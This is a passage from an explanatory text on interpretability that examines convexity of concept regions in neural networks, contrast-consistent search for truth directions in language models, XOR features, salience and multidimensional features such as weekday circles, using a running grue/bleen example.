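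Unfortunately, this relaxation allows grue again. Grue fills two diagonally opposite quarters of the square, and bleen fills the other two. All four quarters meet at the centre, and a straight line from any point in either category to the centre stays within that category. If the two categories can share the central point, as gradual boundaries allow, both are star-shaped.

Even the stricter requirement allows many useless concepts. "Green and between 31 and 34 millimetres long" is convex, but hardly anyone needs a word for it. Douven and Gärdenfors (2018), in *What are natural concepts?*, accept that not every region is a natural concept and propose that natural concepts are the cells of an optimally designed similarity space. Gärdenfors's requirements for a good design include that the concepts be easy to remember, informative, and learnable from a few examples. Whether a region is natural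 then depends partly on the other regions into which the space is divided.

### Two scores for trained networks

*On convex decision regions in deep network representations* (Tětková, Brüsch and colleagues, 2023) presents two measures of convexity in a network. In both, a class's region at a given layer is the set of activations for all inputs that the model assigns to that class, correctly or not.

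To measure *Euclidean convexity*, the researchers choose pairs of inputs that the model assigns to the same class and take their activations at one layer. They mark ten equally spaced points on the straight line between the two activations and feed each point through the remaining layers. A pair's score is the proportion of these points that the model still assigns to the class, and the class's score is the average over all pairs.

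To measure *graph convexity*, they link each input's activations to those of its ten nearest neighbours. They then find the shortest path through these links between two inputs in a class and calculate the proportion of the intermediate points that belong to the class. A directly linked pair scores 1, and a pair with no path scores 0. Unlike the Euclidean score, this one uses only activations that real inputs produced.

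The scores also respond differently to a change of coordinates. Any invertible linear mixing preserves Euclidean convexity, just as it preserves the information available to a linear reader. Rotation, reflection and uniform scaling preserve graph convexity, but stretching one axis may change which points are neighbours. The change from (c, d) to (g, d) isn't linear, so it can change either score.

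We can apply both scores to a layer that stores colour as c and time as d. The table gives the averages over random pairs, with many points on each straight line instead of ten.

| Arrangement of cases | Score | Green | Grue | Bleen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly, with categories filling halves or quarters of the square | Euclidean | 1 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Only at the corners, with later layers computing g from c + d | Euclidean | 1 | 0.75 | 1 |
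| In four separate clusters | Graph | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

In the first arrangement, half of the pairs of grue points lie in the same quarter and score 1. On average, about 27% of a line between opposite quarters lies in the bleen region, so the average score over all pairs is still 0.86. A contrived category can therefore have a high score.

In the second, the later layers compute g with the two ReLU neurons described earlier and output bleen when g is above ½, which happens when c + d is between ½ and 1½. Bleen's region is therefore a diagonal band and gets a perfect score. Bleen is exactly as contrived as grue, but a researcher who tested only bleen would not detect this.

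In the third arrangement, each cluster has more than ten cases and is far from the others, so no links connect the clusters. Half of the green pairs and half of the grue pairs combine a daytime case with a nighttime one and score 0. Graph convexity therefore can't distinguish the two categories.

### Results in five domains

Tětková and colleagues tested networks for five kinds of data. Each network had first learned from data without class labels, which is called *pretraining*. The researchers compared each pretrained network with a version *fine-tuned*, or trained further, to recognise particular classes. To get predicted classes from the pretrained network, they trained only a final linear layer.

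They also calculated a baseline for graph convexity by assigning the classes at random. A point on a path then has roughly a 1 in C chance of belonging to the right class, where C is the number of classes. The table gives this baseline for the pretrained networks.

| Data | Classes | Accuracy before fine-tuning (%) | Accuracy after (%) | Random-label graph score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 1,000 | 46.8 | 83.6 | 0.13 |
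| Activity from wrist sensors | 4 | 72.2 | 77.0 | 25.05 |
| Spoken digits | 10 | 64 | 99.9 | 9.15 |
| Newsgroup posts | 20 | 60 | about 69 | 5.13 |
| Blood cells | 8 | 85.3 | 93.5 | 12.74 |

The real scores were well above these baselines in every domain, and were generally higher after fine-tuning. For blood cells, graph convexity levelled off at 78.4% in the pretrained network and 98.9% in the fine-tuned one. For physical activity, Euclidean convexity in the pretrained network rose from about 80% in the first layer tested to 100% in the last, and the fine-tuned network started higher. Both scores tended to rise through the layers of the speech model. In the pretrained text model, Euclidean convexity rose sharply in the second half of the network, but graph convexity hardly changed. Photographs had the lowest scores, though the large number of classes makes them hard to compare with the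 other domains.

The two scores had a correlation of 0.57 across classes, so they measure related but different things. They were not noticeably correlated in the pretrained text model. Tětková and colleagues attribute this to classes made up of several disconnected groups, which lower graph convexity.

The researchers then tested whether a class's convexity before fine-tuning predicts how well the network will learn it. They compared each class's convexity score in the pretrained network with the fine-tuned network's *recall*, the proportion of the class's examples it recognises. The correlation was 0.24 for Euclidean convexity and 0.22 for graph convexity, each with a margin of error of 0.06.

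Jensen (2025) describes the finding as "the more convex the regions are, the better the model will learn" in *Peeking inside AI brains*, a university news article about the *Nature Communications* version of the work. The preprint's correlations are weaker than this suggests, since convexity accounts for only about 5 or 6% of the variation in recall. The margin of error is about what one would expect if all 1,042 classes were pooled, and 1,000 of these are classes of photographs, so the result may provide little evidence about the other domains. Some classes may also be easy to recognise for other reasons, which could make them both more convex at first and easier to learn later. To show that convexity itself helps, researchers would have to change it and measure the effect on learning.

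Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues (2025), in *Connecting Concept Convexity and Human-Machine Alignment in Deep Neural Networks*, also found that convexity correlated with how closely vision models matched human behaviour, both before and after fine-tuning. This bears more directly on naturalness than classification accuracy does, because people's judgements are a reference outside the network.

### Convexity by construction

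The 100% scores in the last layer are not a discovery about the classes. A classifier's final step gives each class k a score a_k, usually a weighted sum of the last layer's activations, and chooses the class with the highest score. Suppose that class k wins at both x and y. For any other class j and any point between x and y,

a_k(tx + (1 − t)y) = t a_k(x) + (1 − t) a_k(y) > t a_j(x) + (1 − t) a_j(y) = a_j(tx + (1 − t)y).

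Class k therefore wins everywhere on the line between them. The proof does not depend on what the class contains, so it applies equally to a network that classifies things as grue or has memorised random labels. Only earlier layers can provide evidence about whether a category is natural.

The guarantee applies to the classes the model predicts, not the true classes. If a classifier makes mistakes, the examples that really are dogs may not form a convex region, even in the last layer. Graph convexity can also stay below 100% there. For example, the shortest path between two posts on one newsgroup topic may pass through posts on a closely related topic.

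Comparison with random labels is also a weak test for gerrymandering. Tětková and colleagues point out that combining convex regions with AND always gives a convex region, but combining them with OR may not. Suppose a neuron detects "cat or car", where cats and cars are equally common and each fill a convex region. Half of the pairs are two cats or two cars and score 100%, so the combined category scores at least 50% even if everything between cats and cars belongs to other classes. With 1,000 classes, that is hundreds of times the random baseline. The scores of individual pairs would be more informative, because a union of two distant groups would have many pairs near 100% and many near 0%.

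### Curved paths in language models

A low Euclidean score can also be misleading, because the cases of a natural concept may lie along a curve. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave the language model Llama 3.2 long lists of numbers between 0 and 999, drawn from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's predictions for the next one closely matched that distribution. When the team varied the mean from 300 to 700 and kept the standard deviation at 100, the model's activations formed a smooth curve.

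In one experiment, researchers tried to shift a model's predictions from a mean of 300 to a mean of 500 by adding half of the difference between the average activations for 300 and 700. If moving the activations in a straight line were appropriate, the predictions would have formed a normal distribution around 500 with the same spread. Instead, they were much more spread out when their mean reached 500. Moving the activations along a curve fitted to the data kept the predictions closer to the intended distribution.

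"A normal distribution with a standard deviation of 100" is a simple concept, but it includes both ends of the line and not the middle, so it would fail a test of Euclidean convexity. It might still be graph convex, because a graph with enough examples of the intermediate means could follow the curve. Sarfati and colleagues did not calculate either score.

Linear probes could still sort activations into nine values of the mean, with 87% accuracy in the first layer and 99% in the last. Each value's region under these probes is convex, by the argument about classifiers above. But a probe trained to distinguish two neighbouring means became less accurate on pairs further along the curve, so no single direction worked for the whole range.

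If researchers could choose the paths freely, they could make any connected region convex by bending every path to stay inside it. Graph convexity avoids this because its paths depend on the distances between activations, not on the labels. But it needs enough data, because with too few examples the nearest neighbours may be on different parts of a curve, and the shortest path will cut across the gap.

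## Arbitrary features that pass tests for truth

A convexity test starts from a category that somebody has already labelled, but some features have no reliable labels. A researcher who wants to know which claims a language model internally treats as true can't always supply the right answers, because people may not know them. One response is to search for a feature that follows the logic of truth, in which exactly one of a statement and its negation is true. But many contrived features follow the same rule.

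### Contrast-consistent search

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, introduced *contrast-consistent search* (CCS), which trains a probe without labels. For each yes-or-no question, they write a *contrast pair*, in which one text, x⁺, answers "Yes" ("Are cats mammals? Yes") and the other, x⁻, answers "No". For a film review, the two endings are "positive" and "negative". They run both texts through the model and record the activations. They then subtract the average x⁺ activation from each x⁺ activation, and do the same for x⁻. This removes the most obvious difference between the two groups, which is their endings.

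The probe p takes a weighted sum of the activations and turns it into a number between 0 and 1. Training minimises the average over all questions of

[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}².

The first term is 0 when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe that always gave 0.5 would meet that condition, so the other term pushes one of the two probabilities towards 0. The probe's answer to the question is the average ½[p(x⁺) + 1 − p(x⁻)], which counts as "Yes" if it is above ½. The loss doesn't determine which end of the scale means "true", so Burns and colleagues scored the probe both ways and kept the better result.

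CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy across ten datasets and five models. Asking the models directly and calibrating their answers gave 67.2%, and a probe trained with labels gave 83.7%. Burns and colleagues also tested prompts that began with wrongly answered questions. The accuracy of one model's direct answers, UnifiedQA's, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS went from 82.1% to 83.8%. They argued that CCS works because few other features in a language model are likely to have the consistency properties of truth.

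### Every binary feature reaches the lowest loss

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the loss itself gives no reason to expect truth. Let h be any rule that assigns 0 or 1 to each question, such as whether the question contains an even number of letters. Define a probe by

p(x⁺) = h and p(x⁻) = 1 − h.

The first term of the loss is [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = 0. Since h is either 0 or 1, one of h and 1 − h is 0, so the other term is also 0. The total loss is therefore 0, the lowest possible value. The probe's answer is ½[h + 1 − (1 − h)] = h, which is exactly the arbitrary feature.

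The second theorem covers probes that are less than certain. Any probe p produces a yes-or-no classifier f. It can be turned into a classifier for h by keeping p's probabilities on questions where f and h agree and replacing both with one minus their value where f and h disagree, which amounts to combining p with the XOR of f and h. For example, if p(x⁺) = 0.9 and p(x⁻) = 0.2, flipping gives 0.1 and 0.8. The answer changes from "Yes" to "No", but the sum of the two probabilities still differs from 1 by 0.1.

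The confidence term does change, from 0.2² to 0.1², because it rewards values near 0 but not values near 1. Farquhar and colleagues regard this as an unmotivated bias in the original loss and correct it by taking the minimum of p(x⁺), p(x⁻), 1 − p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻), which is 0.1 both before and after the flip. Every probe then has, for every h, a counterpart probe with exactly the same corrected loss.

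Farquhar and colleagues caution that the theorems show only that the arbitrary probes exist. Training may not find them, and a probe of the permitted kind may not be able to express them. A linear probe followed by a sigmoid can approach 0 and 1 but not reach them, and its weights have to produce h from the activations. Subtracting the group averages also rules out some choices of h. It makes a linear probe's average score before the sigmoid the same for x⁺ as for x⁻, so the probe can't answer "Yes" to every question. But this restriction doesn't exclude a feature that divides the questions in half. Which of the available features a probe learns then depends on the model, the prompt and the training method.

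### Banana, shed and Alice

To see what probes learn in practice, Farquhar and colleagues added distractions to the prompts. Besides CCS, they tested PCA, which splits the contrast pairs along the direction in which their differences vary most, and k-means, which sorts the differences into two clusters. They ran each method with 50 random seeds, using Chinchilla-70B, T5-11B and T5-FLAN-XXL, a version of T5-11B fine-tuned to follow instructions.

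In the first experiment, each film-review prompt ended with either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random. With Chinchilla, the accuracy of all three methods on the sentiment of the review fell to 50%. PCA and k-means mostly detected the final word instead. CCS's results varied with the random seed, and many of its probes distinguished "Banana" from "Shed" with 100% accuracy. Logistic regression trained on sentiment labels still worked well, so the model had not lost the information about sentiment.

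The result varied by task and model. When the task was to identify the topic of a text, PCA and k-means still found it in Chinchilla's activations. The extra words also had less effect on T5-FLAN-XXL than on the other models.

Real datasets are unlikely to end in random words, so the next experiment used an opinion. The prompt described Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies, and included either "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative", chosen at random. The methods then predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. One mention of her opinion was enough for Chinchilla and T5-11B, but the results for T5-FLAN-XXL use five mentions.

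A subtler prompt showed Alice answering questions about topics but did not give her view of the text in question. She dislikes capitalism, so she always answered wrongly when the topic was a company. On company texts, almost half of the CCS probes for Chinchilla gave the answer Alice would have given, and they did well on other topics. PCA and k-means were mostly accurate on both company texts and other topics, although a plot of the activations had clusters for Alice's answer as well as for the correct one.

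Farquhar and colleagues say the probe in the film-review experiment may have detected either Alice's opinion or only whether the prompt's two sentiment words, each "positive" or "negative", matched. They also found that CCS and PCA agreed more often than their accuracies would predict. PCA does not use the logic of negation, so that logic probably contributes little to CCS's success.

### What the banana probe needs from the model

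A successful banana probe has to give opposite answers to x⁺ and x⁻, even though both texts end in the same word. Code the values as +1 and −1. Let a be the label in the text ("positive" is +1), r the real sentiment of the review, and b the final word (banana is +1). The text is true when a and r match, so its truth is the product ar. A product of this kind is XOR in the ±1 coding, up to which value counts as 1. Suppose the activations are

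a v₁ + r v₂ + b v₃ + ar v₄ + ab v₅,

where each v is a direction and r and b are balanced and independent. Subtracting the group averages removes the term in v₁. The difference between the activations for x⁺ and x⁻ is then

2r v₄ + 2b v₅.

PCA picks whichever of v₄ and v₅ is longer. If v₅ were zero, the two texts would have the same banana component, and no linear probe could give them opposite answers. The experiment therefore implies that Chinchilla has a direction for the XOR of the label and an unrelated word. Truth is also an XOR in this set-up, so its form doesn't distinguish it from the contrived feature.

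### XORs of unrelated features

*Compressed Computation* (2025) discusses an observation by Marks (2024) that directions for XORs are common in language models. Marks had doubted that a model would compute an XOR that wasn't useful, and ran experiments on LLaMA-2-13B expecting to confirm this doubt.

The texts were statements such as "The city of Calgary is in Canada" and their negations. Half began with "Alice:" and half with "Bob:". Marks recorded the activations in layer 14 at the final full stop, trained linear probes on 80% of the statements and tested them on the rest. The probes could detect whether a statement began with "Alice" and whether it contained "not". They could also detect the XOR of the two (whether exactly one was true) with perfect or nearly perfect accuracy, although it has no obvious use. Marks found the same for random passages followed by "true" or "false" and then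 "banana" or "shed".

A probe can reach 75% accuracy on an XOR without any direction for it by computing OR, which matches XOR in three of the four cases. As a control, Marks shuffled each of the model's weight matrices and repeated the probes. They could still detect "Alice" and "not", as expected, since the same word always has the same initial vector, but the XOR probe no longer beat 75%. The XOR direction therefore seems to come from something the model learned, and not merely from having thousands of dimensions.

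With only 1,500 statements in each set, compared with 5,120 dimensions, some probes in the control scored below 50%, probably because the full dataset was balanced. If exactly half of the statements about India are true and the training set happens to contain more of the true ones, the test set must contain more of the false ones. A probe that learns "India means true" will then do worse than chance. This bias lowers test scores, so it can't explain nearly perfect ones.

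A replication on another model produced weaker results. It used product reviews that began with "Alice" or "Bob". Probes identified the name and the sentiment with over 90% accuracy, but reached at most 75% on the XOR of the two, which a probe could match by computing OR instead. The researcher described these results as preliminary.

The strongest version of the claim, that a model linearly represents every XOR of its features, can't be true. With n independent binary features, there are 2ⁿ XORs, including those of three or more features. A theorem of Jürgen Forster implies that linear probes can read all of them without error only if the number of dimensions plus one is at least 2^(n/2). For 25 features, a model would need at least 5,792 dimensions, more than LLaMA-2-13B has. Models may still represent many XORs of pairs.

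### Interference and usefulness

One explanation is interference between features. A model may compute feature a slightly differently when feature b is present, for example because both depend on the same attention heads. Suppose it writes a along the direction v when b = +1 and along v′ when b = −1. The total is

a(v + v′)/2 + ab(v − v′)/2,

so any consistent difference between v and v′ creates a direction for the XOR. If v and v′ are equally long and 20 degrees apart, the XOR term is about 18% as long as the term for a, and accounts for about 3% as much variance. Interference therefore predicts that XORs are readable but faint. In Marks's experiment, "not" lay along the direction of greatest variation and "Alice" along the third, while their XOR was visible only from about the sixth direction onwards.

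The rival explanation is that the model computes XORs because they are useful. Once a layer contains a, b and their XOR, the next layer can compute any rule about a and b with a weighted sum and a threshold. Some XORs have an obvious use. For example, whether "No" is the right answer depends on both the word "No" and the preceding claim. But it is hard to think of a use for the XOR of "Alice" and "not". To explain XORs like this one, the model would have to compute many XORs in case some turned out to be useful.

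*Compressed Computation* gives an explanation between these two. In a toy model of a network that has to compute ANDs of its inputs, the neurons that do this work also make XOR linearly readable. As with colour and time, a linear reader that also has the AND of two inputs can read their XOR. Four classes of neurons, A, B1, B2 and C, provide these two readouts:

v₁ ≈ 4A − 4B1 + (8/3)B2 − (8/3)C,

v₁ XOR v₂ ≈ (20/3)B1 + (20/3)B2 − (40/3)C.

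The weights for the input itself, treated as a list of four numbers, have a length of about 6.8, and those for the XOR have a length of about 16.3. The usual training penalty on large weights therefore favours the input. This explains how probes could still work on new data even if XORs are common, although the evidence comes from a toy model, not a language model.

### Training by day and testing at night

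The effect of an XOR direction on a probe is easy to calculate for colour and grue. Code green, day and grue as +1 and their opposites as −1, so that g = cd. Suppose a network stores the three values along perpendicular directions, with g at scale s:

h = (c, d, sg).

A researcher trains a probe for colour on daytime examples only. By day g = c, so the two training points are (1, 1, s) for green and (−1, 1, −s) for blue. Among the probes that score these +1 and −1, the one with the smallest weights is

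w = (1, 0, s)/(1 + s²).

It relies partly on colour and partly on grue. At night g = −c, so its score becomes

c(1 − s²)/(1 + s²).

If colour and grue are equally salient (s = 1), every score at night is 0 and the probe does no better than chance. If grue has half the scale of colour, and therefore a quarter of the variance, the scores are ±0.6, so the probe is still always right but by a smaller margin. If grue has twice the scale of colour, the scores have the wrong sign and the probe gets every nighttime case wrong.

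A smaller margin lowers accuracy once there is noise. If the network adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 in each direction, the probe with s = ½ is about 98.7% accurate by day and 91% at night.

Real test data may differ from the training data in many ways at once. Suppose ten conditions are constant during training, and the network stores the XOR of colour with each of them at half scale. After m of the conditions have changed, the score for a green thing is

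[1 + ¼(10 − 2m)]/3.5.

This value falls from 0.86 after one change to 0 after seven and −0.43 after ten. A probe could gradually become less reliable as conditions differ more from those in training, and eventually give reversed answers. Adding examples from both values of a condition removes its XOR from the smallest-weight probe, but few researchers could do this for every condition a language model represents.

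### Cross-condition generalisation and shattering dimension

The same idea provides a test. Bernardi and colleagues (2020) defined two measures in *The Geometry of Abstraction in the Hippocampus and Prefrontal Cortex*, a study of neurons in monkeys. *Cross-condition generalisation* is a linear classifier's accuracy on conditions held out of its training data, averaged over different choices of held-out conditions. *Shattering dimension* is the average accuracy of linear classifiers over all the ways of dividing the conditions into two equal groups, however arbitrary. Eight conditions can be divided in 35 ways, while the four combinations of colour and time can be divided in only three, which correspond to colour, time and grue.

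The table applies both measures to four networks. For cross-condition generalisation, each probe is trained on one time of day and tested on the other, and the columns show its test accuracy in per cent. For shattering dimension, each value is the highest accuracy a linear boundary can reach, which is 75% for an XOR that the network doesn't store.

| Stored values | Shattering dimension | Colour, at the other time of day | Grue, at the other time of day |
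|---|---|---|---|
| c, d | 91.7 | 100 | 0 |
| g, d | 91.7 | 0 | 100 |
| c, d, g | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| c, d, g at half scale | 100 | 100 | 0 |

Shattering dimension doesn't distinguish colour from grue, because it treats all groupings alike. A high value, like a probe's success on random labels, is a warning that arbitrary groupings can be decoded too. Cross-condition generalisation separates colour from grue in every row except the third. In that row the four cases are equally far apart, so the geometry gives no reason to prefer any of the three divisions.

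The last row shows that a network can make every grouping readable and still favour colour when a probe has to generalise. Bernardi and colleagues reported this kind of combination in their recordings.

Marks's data include a version of this test. Truth probes trained on statements beginning with "Alice" worked well on statements beginning with "Bob", but probes trained on plain statements worked less well on negated ones. Going by the calculation above, this may be because the XOR of truth with negation is more salient than the XOR of truth with the speaker's name.

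The test measures features relative to the arrangement of the activations and a list of conditions, so it favours grue for the network that stores (g, d). Like synergy, it gives no information about a condition that never varies.

### Salience as a way to exclude contrived features

If natural features are usually more salient than XORs, researchers could discard the faint directions. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, measured salience by predicting each activation from the feature's value with a linear regression. The share of variance this explains is

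R² = 1 − E‖Wf − h‖² / E‖h‖²,

where f is the feature's value, h is the list of activations with their average subtracted, and W contains the regression weights. In the network that stores c, d and half of g, colour has an R² of 1/2.25, or 44%, and grue has 11%.

Small networks learned to compute two features of 32 binary inputs perfectly. The easy feature was the value of a single input. The hard one was whether an odd number of four other inputs were 1, which is the XOR of those inputs. Both features were equally important to the output, but the easy one accounted for far more of the variance in the last layer before the output. Its share kept growing long after the network had learned it, especially while the network was learning the hard one.

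This supports the idea that XORs tend to be faint even when a network needs them. The effect also has practical consequences. When Lampinen and colleagues kept only the two main directions of variation in one network, its output was still perfectly accurate for the easy feature, but it was at chance for the hard feature until they kept at least four. They also trained new classifiers on the networks' activations to predict a label that both features predicted equally well. When both features predicted the label strongly, the classifiers relied mainly on the easy one.

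The preference is a tendency, however, and it depends on several things besides complexity:

- *Order of learning.* Training on the hard feature first narrowed the gap. For many hard features it vanished once the researchers also counted every pattern of the relevant inputs, since a network can compute an XOR through various intermediate steps.
- *Frequency.* Features that were present in 10% of examples were less salient than equally difficult ones present in half. Part of this is arithmetic, because a binary feature with a frequency of 10% has only 36% of the variance of an evenly split one at the same scale.
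- *Architecture and training.* Image networks without residual connections favoured colour, but ResNets trained on single objects favoured shape, although colour was still easier to learn. Small networks trained with the Adam optimiser and a moderate amount of dropout slightly favoured the hard feature.

A salience threshold would therefore discard some rare or difficult features that a network depends on, and it could keep useless ones. Banana and shed are trivial to detect, and they were picked over sentiment because they were salient. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) gives a theoretical example of the same risk. It analyses two-layer networks that can learn either a real signal (an XOR) or a spurious shortcut, and proves that the usual training method prioritizes the shortcut. The proof covers only one feature of each kind.

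Salience also depends on the data. In a collection of English texts, the feature "is in English" has no variance, but adding Spanish texts could make it one of the most salient features. Anyone who uses salience to measure naturalness therefore has to justify the choice of texts. A rule against XORs would also remove the feature that CCS was supposed to find, because the truth of an answer in a contrast pair is itself an XOR.

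### Uniformity across subjects

Herrmann and Levinstein proposed a different filter in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024). To count as representing a language model's beliefs, something inside the model should be accurate, coherent, uniform across subjects, and used by the model. *Uniformity* means the same internal representation should track truth in geography, arithmetic and every other domain. A probe that used one direction for geography and an unrelated one for arithmetic could be accurate overall but would fail this requirement.

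The daytime colour probe with s = 1 would fail the uniformity requirement because it works only by day. The requirement would also count against a truth probe that fails when statements contain "not". But it doesn't exclude grue. If a network stores g along a dedicated direction, a probe that reads this direction is correct by day and by night, so the network represents grue uniformly. The requirement tests whether one representation works for a given label in all cases, but it doesn't determine which label to test.

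A direction that represents one person's beliefs can also pass tests for truth. If a model has a single direction for what Alice believes, and Alice is right about nearly everything, that direction is accurate, coherent and uniform. Researchers can distinguish it from a direction for truth only by using statements Alice is wrong about, and they need to know the correct answers to label those statements.

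The result of a uniformity test also depends on how the probe is trained. Ying and colleagues found evidence against uniformity when probes trained on one kind of truth failed on others, but evidence for it when a probe trained on all the kinds together did well on each. In the network that stores c, d and g equally, colour probes trained at one time of day perform at chance at the other, but a probe trained on all four cases is perfect and uses only c. Success after joint training is therefore the weaker evidence, because it shows only that a common direction exists, not that it is prominent in the network.

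### Finding a concept by its shape

CCS is a simple case of a broader proposal to find a concept by its *shape*, the pattern of relations that its cases have to satisfy. Negation is a very loose pattern, so one might add more of the laws of logic, such as the rule that "A and B" is true exactly when A and B are both true.

In the running example, we can build 16 different statements from "it is green" and "it is day" with AND, OR and NOT, counting logically equivalent statements as one. They form eight pairs of a statement and its negation. CCS requires only that the two statements in each pair get opposite answers, which leaves 2⁸ = 256 ways to assign true and false. Requiring the answers to obey all the laws of logic would leave only four, one for each combination of colour and time.

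That is a large improvement, but the four that remain are equally logical, so logic can't determine which is correct. They could be the beliefs of four people who disagree about what they are looking at. Burns has suggested that a language model may contain only a few truth-like features, so researchers could list them and pick out the model's own knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues doubt this, because predicting internet text requires keeping track of what many political groups, cultures and famous people believe, and each set of beliefs may be roughly consistent.

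A researcher also can't tell what a statement is about from the shape of its logical relations to other statements. The four combinations of colour and time can be rearranged in 24 ways, and each rearrangement turns the 16 statements into one another while preserving every logical relation between them. One rearrangement swaps "it is green" with "it is grue" and leaves "it is day" unchanged. To find the statement about green, a researcher needs a relation that this rearrangement would break, such as a connection to an image's pixels or to how someone would act.

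## Mixtures and exceptions inside a single feature

Suppose a unit in a vision model is active for the heads of dogs and the fronts of cars. It may be storing two concepts, or one concept that people have no word for. A feature can lack conceptual unity because it is a *mixture* of unrelated cases, or because it has *exceptions*, cases it should include but doesn't.

### Two concepts, or one without a name

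The usual explanation for why one unit responds to two concepts is that the network has too few units to give each concept its own. Dog heads and car fronts rarely appear in the same picture, so a network can use one unit for both with little interference. If each appears independently in 5% of pictures, both appear in only 0.25%. The network can use other units to tell which of the two is present. For example, four units form six different pairs, so a network could represent six concepts by activating a different pair for each. Every unit would then respond to three concepts, but the network could still tell all six apart.

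A feature that looks like a mixture may still track a single concept, because people shouldn't expect to recognise every concept a network uses. A researcher who had never studied thermodynamics might examine a unit that tracks entropy, roughly the disorder of a physical system. Its activity would rise when the system got warmer and when two gases mixed, so the researcher would probably call it polysemantic. Mu and Andreas found a similar neuron, whose formula seemed to list unrelated objects until someone noticed the vertical rails they had in common.

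A unit can also respond to several things because of the calculation it contributes to. A network can multiply x and y using

xy = (x + y)²/4 − (x − y)²/4,

with some units for x + y and others for x − y. A researcher who varied one input at a time would find units that respond to both, even if the network had plenty of room for separate units.

Evidence from the rest of the network can help settle such cases. If later layers respond differently to dogs and cars, the network distinguishes them, but it may still have a concept that covers both, just as a network can distinguish dogs from cats and still have a concept of an animal. A better test is to increase the activity of this unit alone. If this makes "dog" more likely for pictures of dogs and "car" more likely for pictures of cars, the unit is probably part of two separate codes. If it has the same effect on both, a shared concept is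 more plausible.

Anyone who claims that a unit represents one concept should be able to predict its response to new images. Headlights above a grille look a little like eyes above a mouth, so the concept might be "two round things above a wide one". The unit should then respond to an electrical socket with the same layout, but not to a dog's head in profile. If it does the opposite, that description is wrong and a mixture becomes more likely.

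### Reducible and irreducible features

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, give a statistical definition of unity for features that take up several dimensions. Their feature f assigns a list of numbers to each input on which it is active. It is *reducible* if some rotation and shift divides those numbers into two parts, a and b, that meet at least one of these conditions:

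- *Separability*: a and b are statistically independent.
- *Mixture*: in some cases b is 0 and only a varies, and these cases don't overlap with the rest.

A feature that is neither separable nor a mixture is *irreducible*. Engels and colleagues give latitude and longitude as an example of a separable feature. Their example of a mixture is a code for dog breeds in which each breed has its own dimension.

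Real activations rarely meet either condition exactly, so they also define two indices:

S(f) = min I(a; b), over all rotations,

M(f) = max P(|v · f + c| < ε√E[(v · f + c)²]), over all v and c.

The *separability index* S is the mutual information that remains between the two parts after the best possible split, so a low value means the feature is close to separable. In two dimensions, the *mixture index* M is the largest share of cases that fit inside a thin band around a straight line. The parameter ε sets the width of the band and was 0.1 in the tests on language models. A high M suggests a mixture, because many cases then need only one dimension. An irreducible feature should have a high S and a low M.

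The table shows the indices for some simple arrangements of points and for a group of weekday activations that Engels and colleagues found in GPT-2. The simple arrangements have no noise. Dog heads and car fronts are equally common, never occur together, and have strengths between 1 and 2.

| Feature | S (bits) | M |
|---|---|---|
| Colour and time, at the corners of a square | 0 | 0.50 |
| Grue and time, at the corners of a square | 0 | 0.50 |
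| Dog heads along one axis, car fronts along the other | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Seven weekdays, evenly spaced around a circle | 1.95 | 0.29 |
| Weekdays in GPT-2 | 0.95 | 0.48 |

Colour and time are independent, and so are grue and time, so both pairs are reducible. A rotation can't turn one pair into the other, because it produces only weighted sums of c and d, and their XOR isn't a weighted sum. The test therefore correctly finds two features in each network, but it doesn't favour either pair.

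In the third row, knowing whether the dog coordinate is zero reveals whether the picture shows a car, which is 1 bit of information. The feature therefore isn't separable, but it is a mixture, since a line along the dog axis includes half of the cases. For the weekdays, no line passes through more than two of the seven points, so M is 2/7. Under a strict reading, the definition would count even this as a mixture, because two of the points lie on a line. Whether the weekdays form one feature is therefore a matter of degree.

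The indices also depend on the data. If 90% of cases were either green by day or blue by night, S for colour and time would rise from 0 to 0.47 bits. The best split would then be into their sum and difference, even though colour and time would still be different concepts. Latitude and longitude have the same problem, because the places people write about are not spread evenly over the globe.

### Circles for weekdays and months

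An SAE gives each latent a single direction, so a two-dimensional feature has to appear as a group of latents. In a toy experiment with points on one circle, Engels and colleagues found that an SAE with two latents had to use both for every point. SAEs with ten latents spread their directions around the circle, and no choice of directions was more natural than another. This may be one reason SAEs trained from different seeds learn different latents.

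To find such groups in GPT-2, they sorted about 25,000 latents from one layer into 1,000 clusters with similar directions. They rebuilt the activations from each cluster separately, projected them onto pairs of principal components, and calculated the two indices. They also inspected about 500 clusters by eye. Three showed clear circles, one with the days of the week in order, one with the months, and one with the years of the twentieth century. Ranked by (1 − M) × S, these clusters came 9th, 28th and 15th out of 1,000. The indices can therefore help narrow a search, but several higher-scoring clusters had no such obvious interpretation.

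In a larger model, Mistral 7B, the team inspected roughly 2,000 clusters and again found circles for days and months. Tokens for "winter" lay between December and January. When a prompt mentioned a time very early or very late on a given day, the activation moved towards the previous or next day. The circle of days therefore seems to represent time continuously rather than as seven separate labels.

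To test whether models use the circles, Engels and colleagues gave them prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. The researchers trained a linear probe to map the activations for a day onto a circle. They then moved the point to another day's position and set the rest of the activation to its average value. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as effectively as replacing the whole layer with activations from a prompt about the other day. When they tried points inside and outside the circle, the point's angle largely determined the answer.

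Intervening with the circle from the SAE cluster also worked. In layer 8 of Mistral, it changed the difference in score between the old and new answers to −2.01 on average, compared with −2.58 for the probe's circle (lower is better). In layer 6, the SAE's circle still reached −2.32, while the layer 8 probe had almost no effect. This is fairly good evidence that the cluster corresponds to something the model uses, not just to a pattern the probe imposed.

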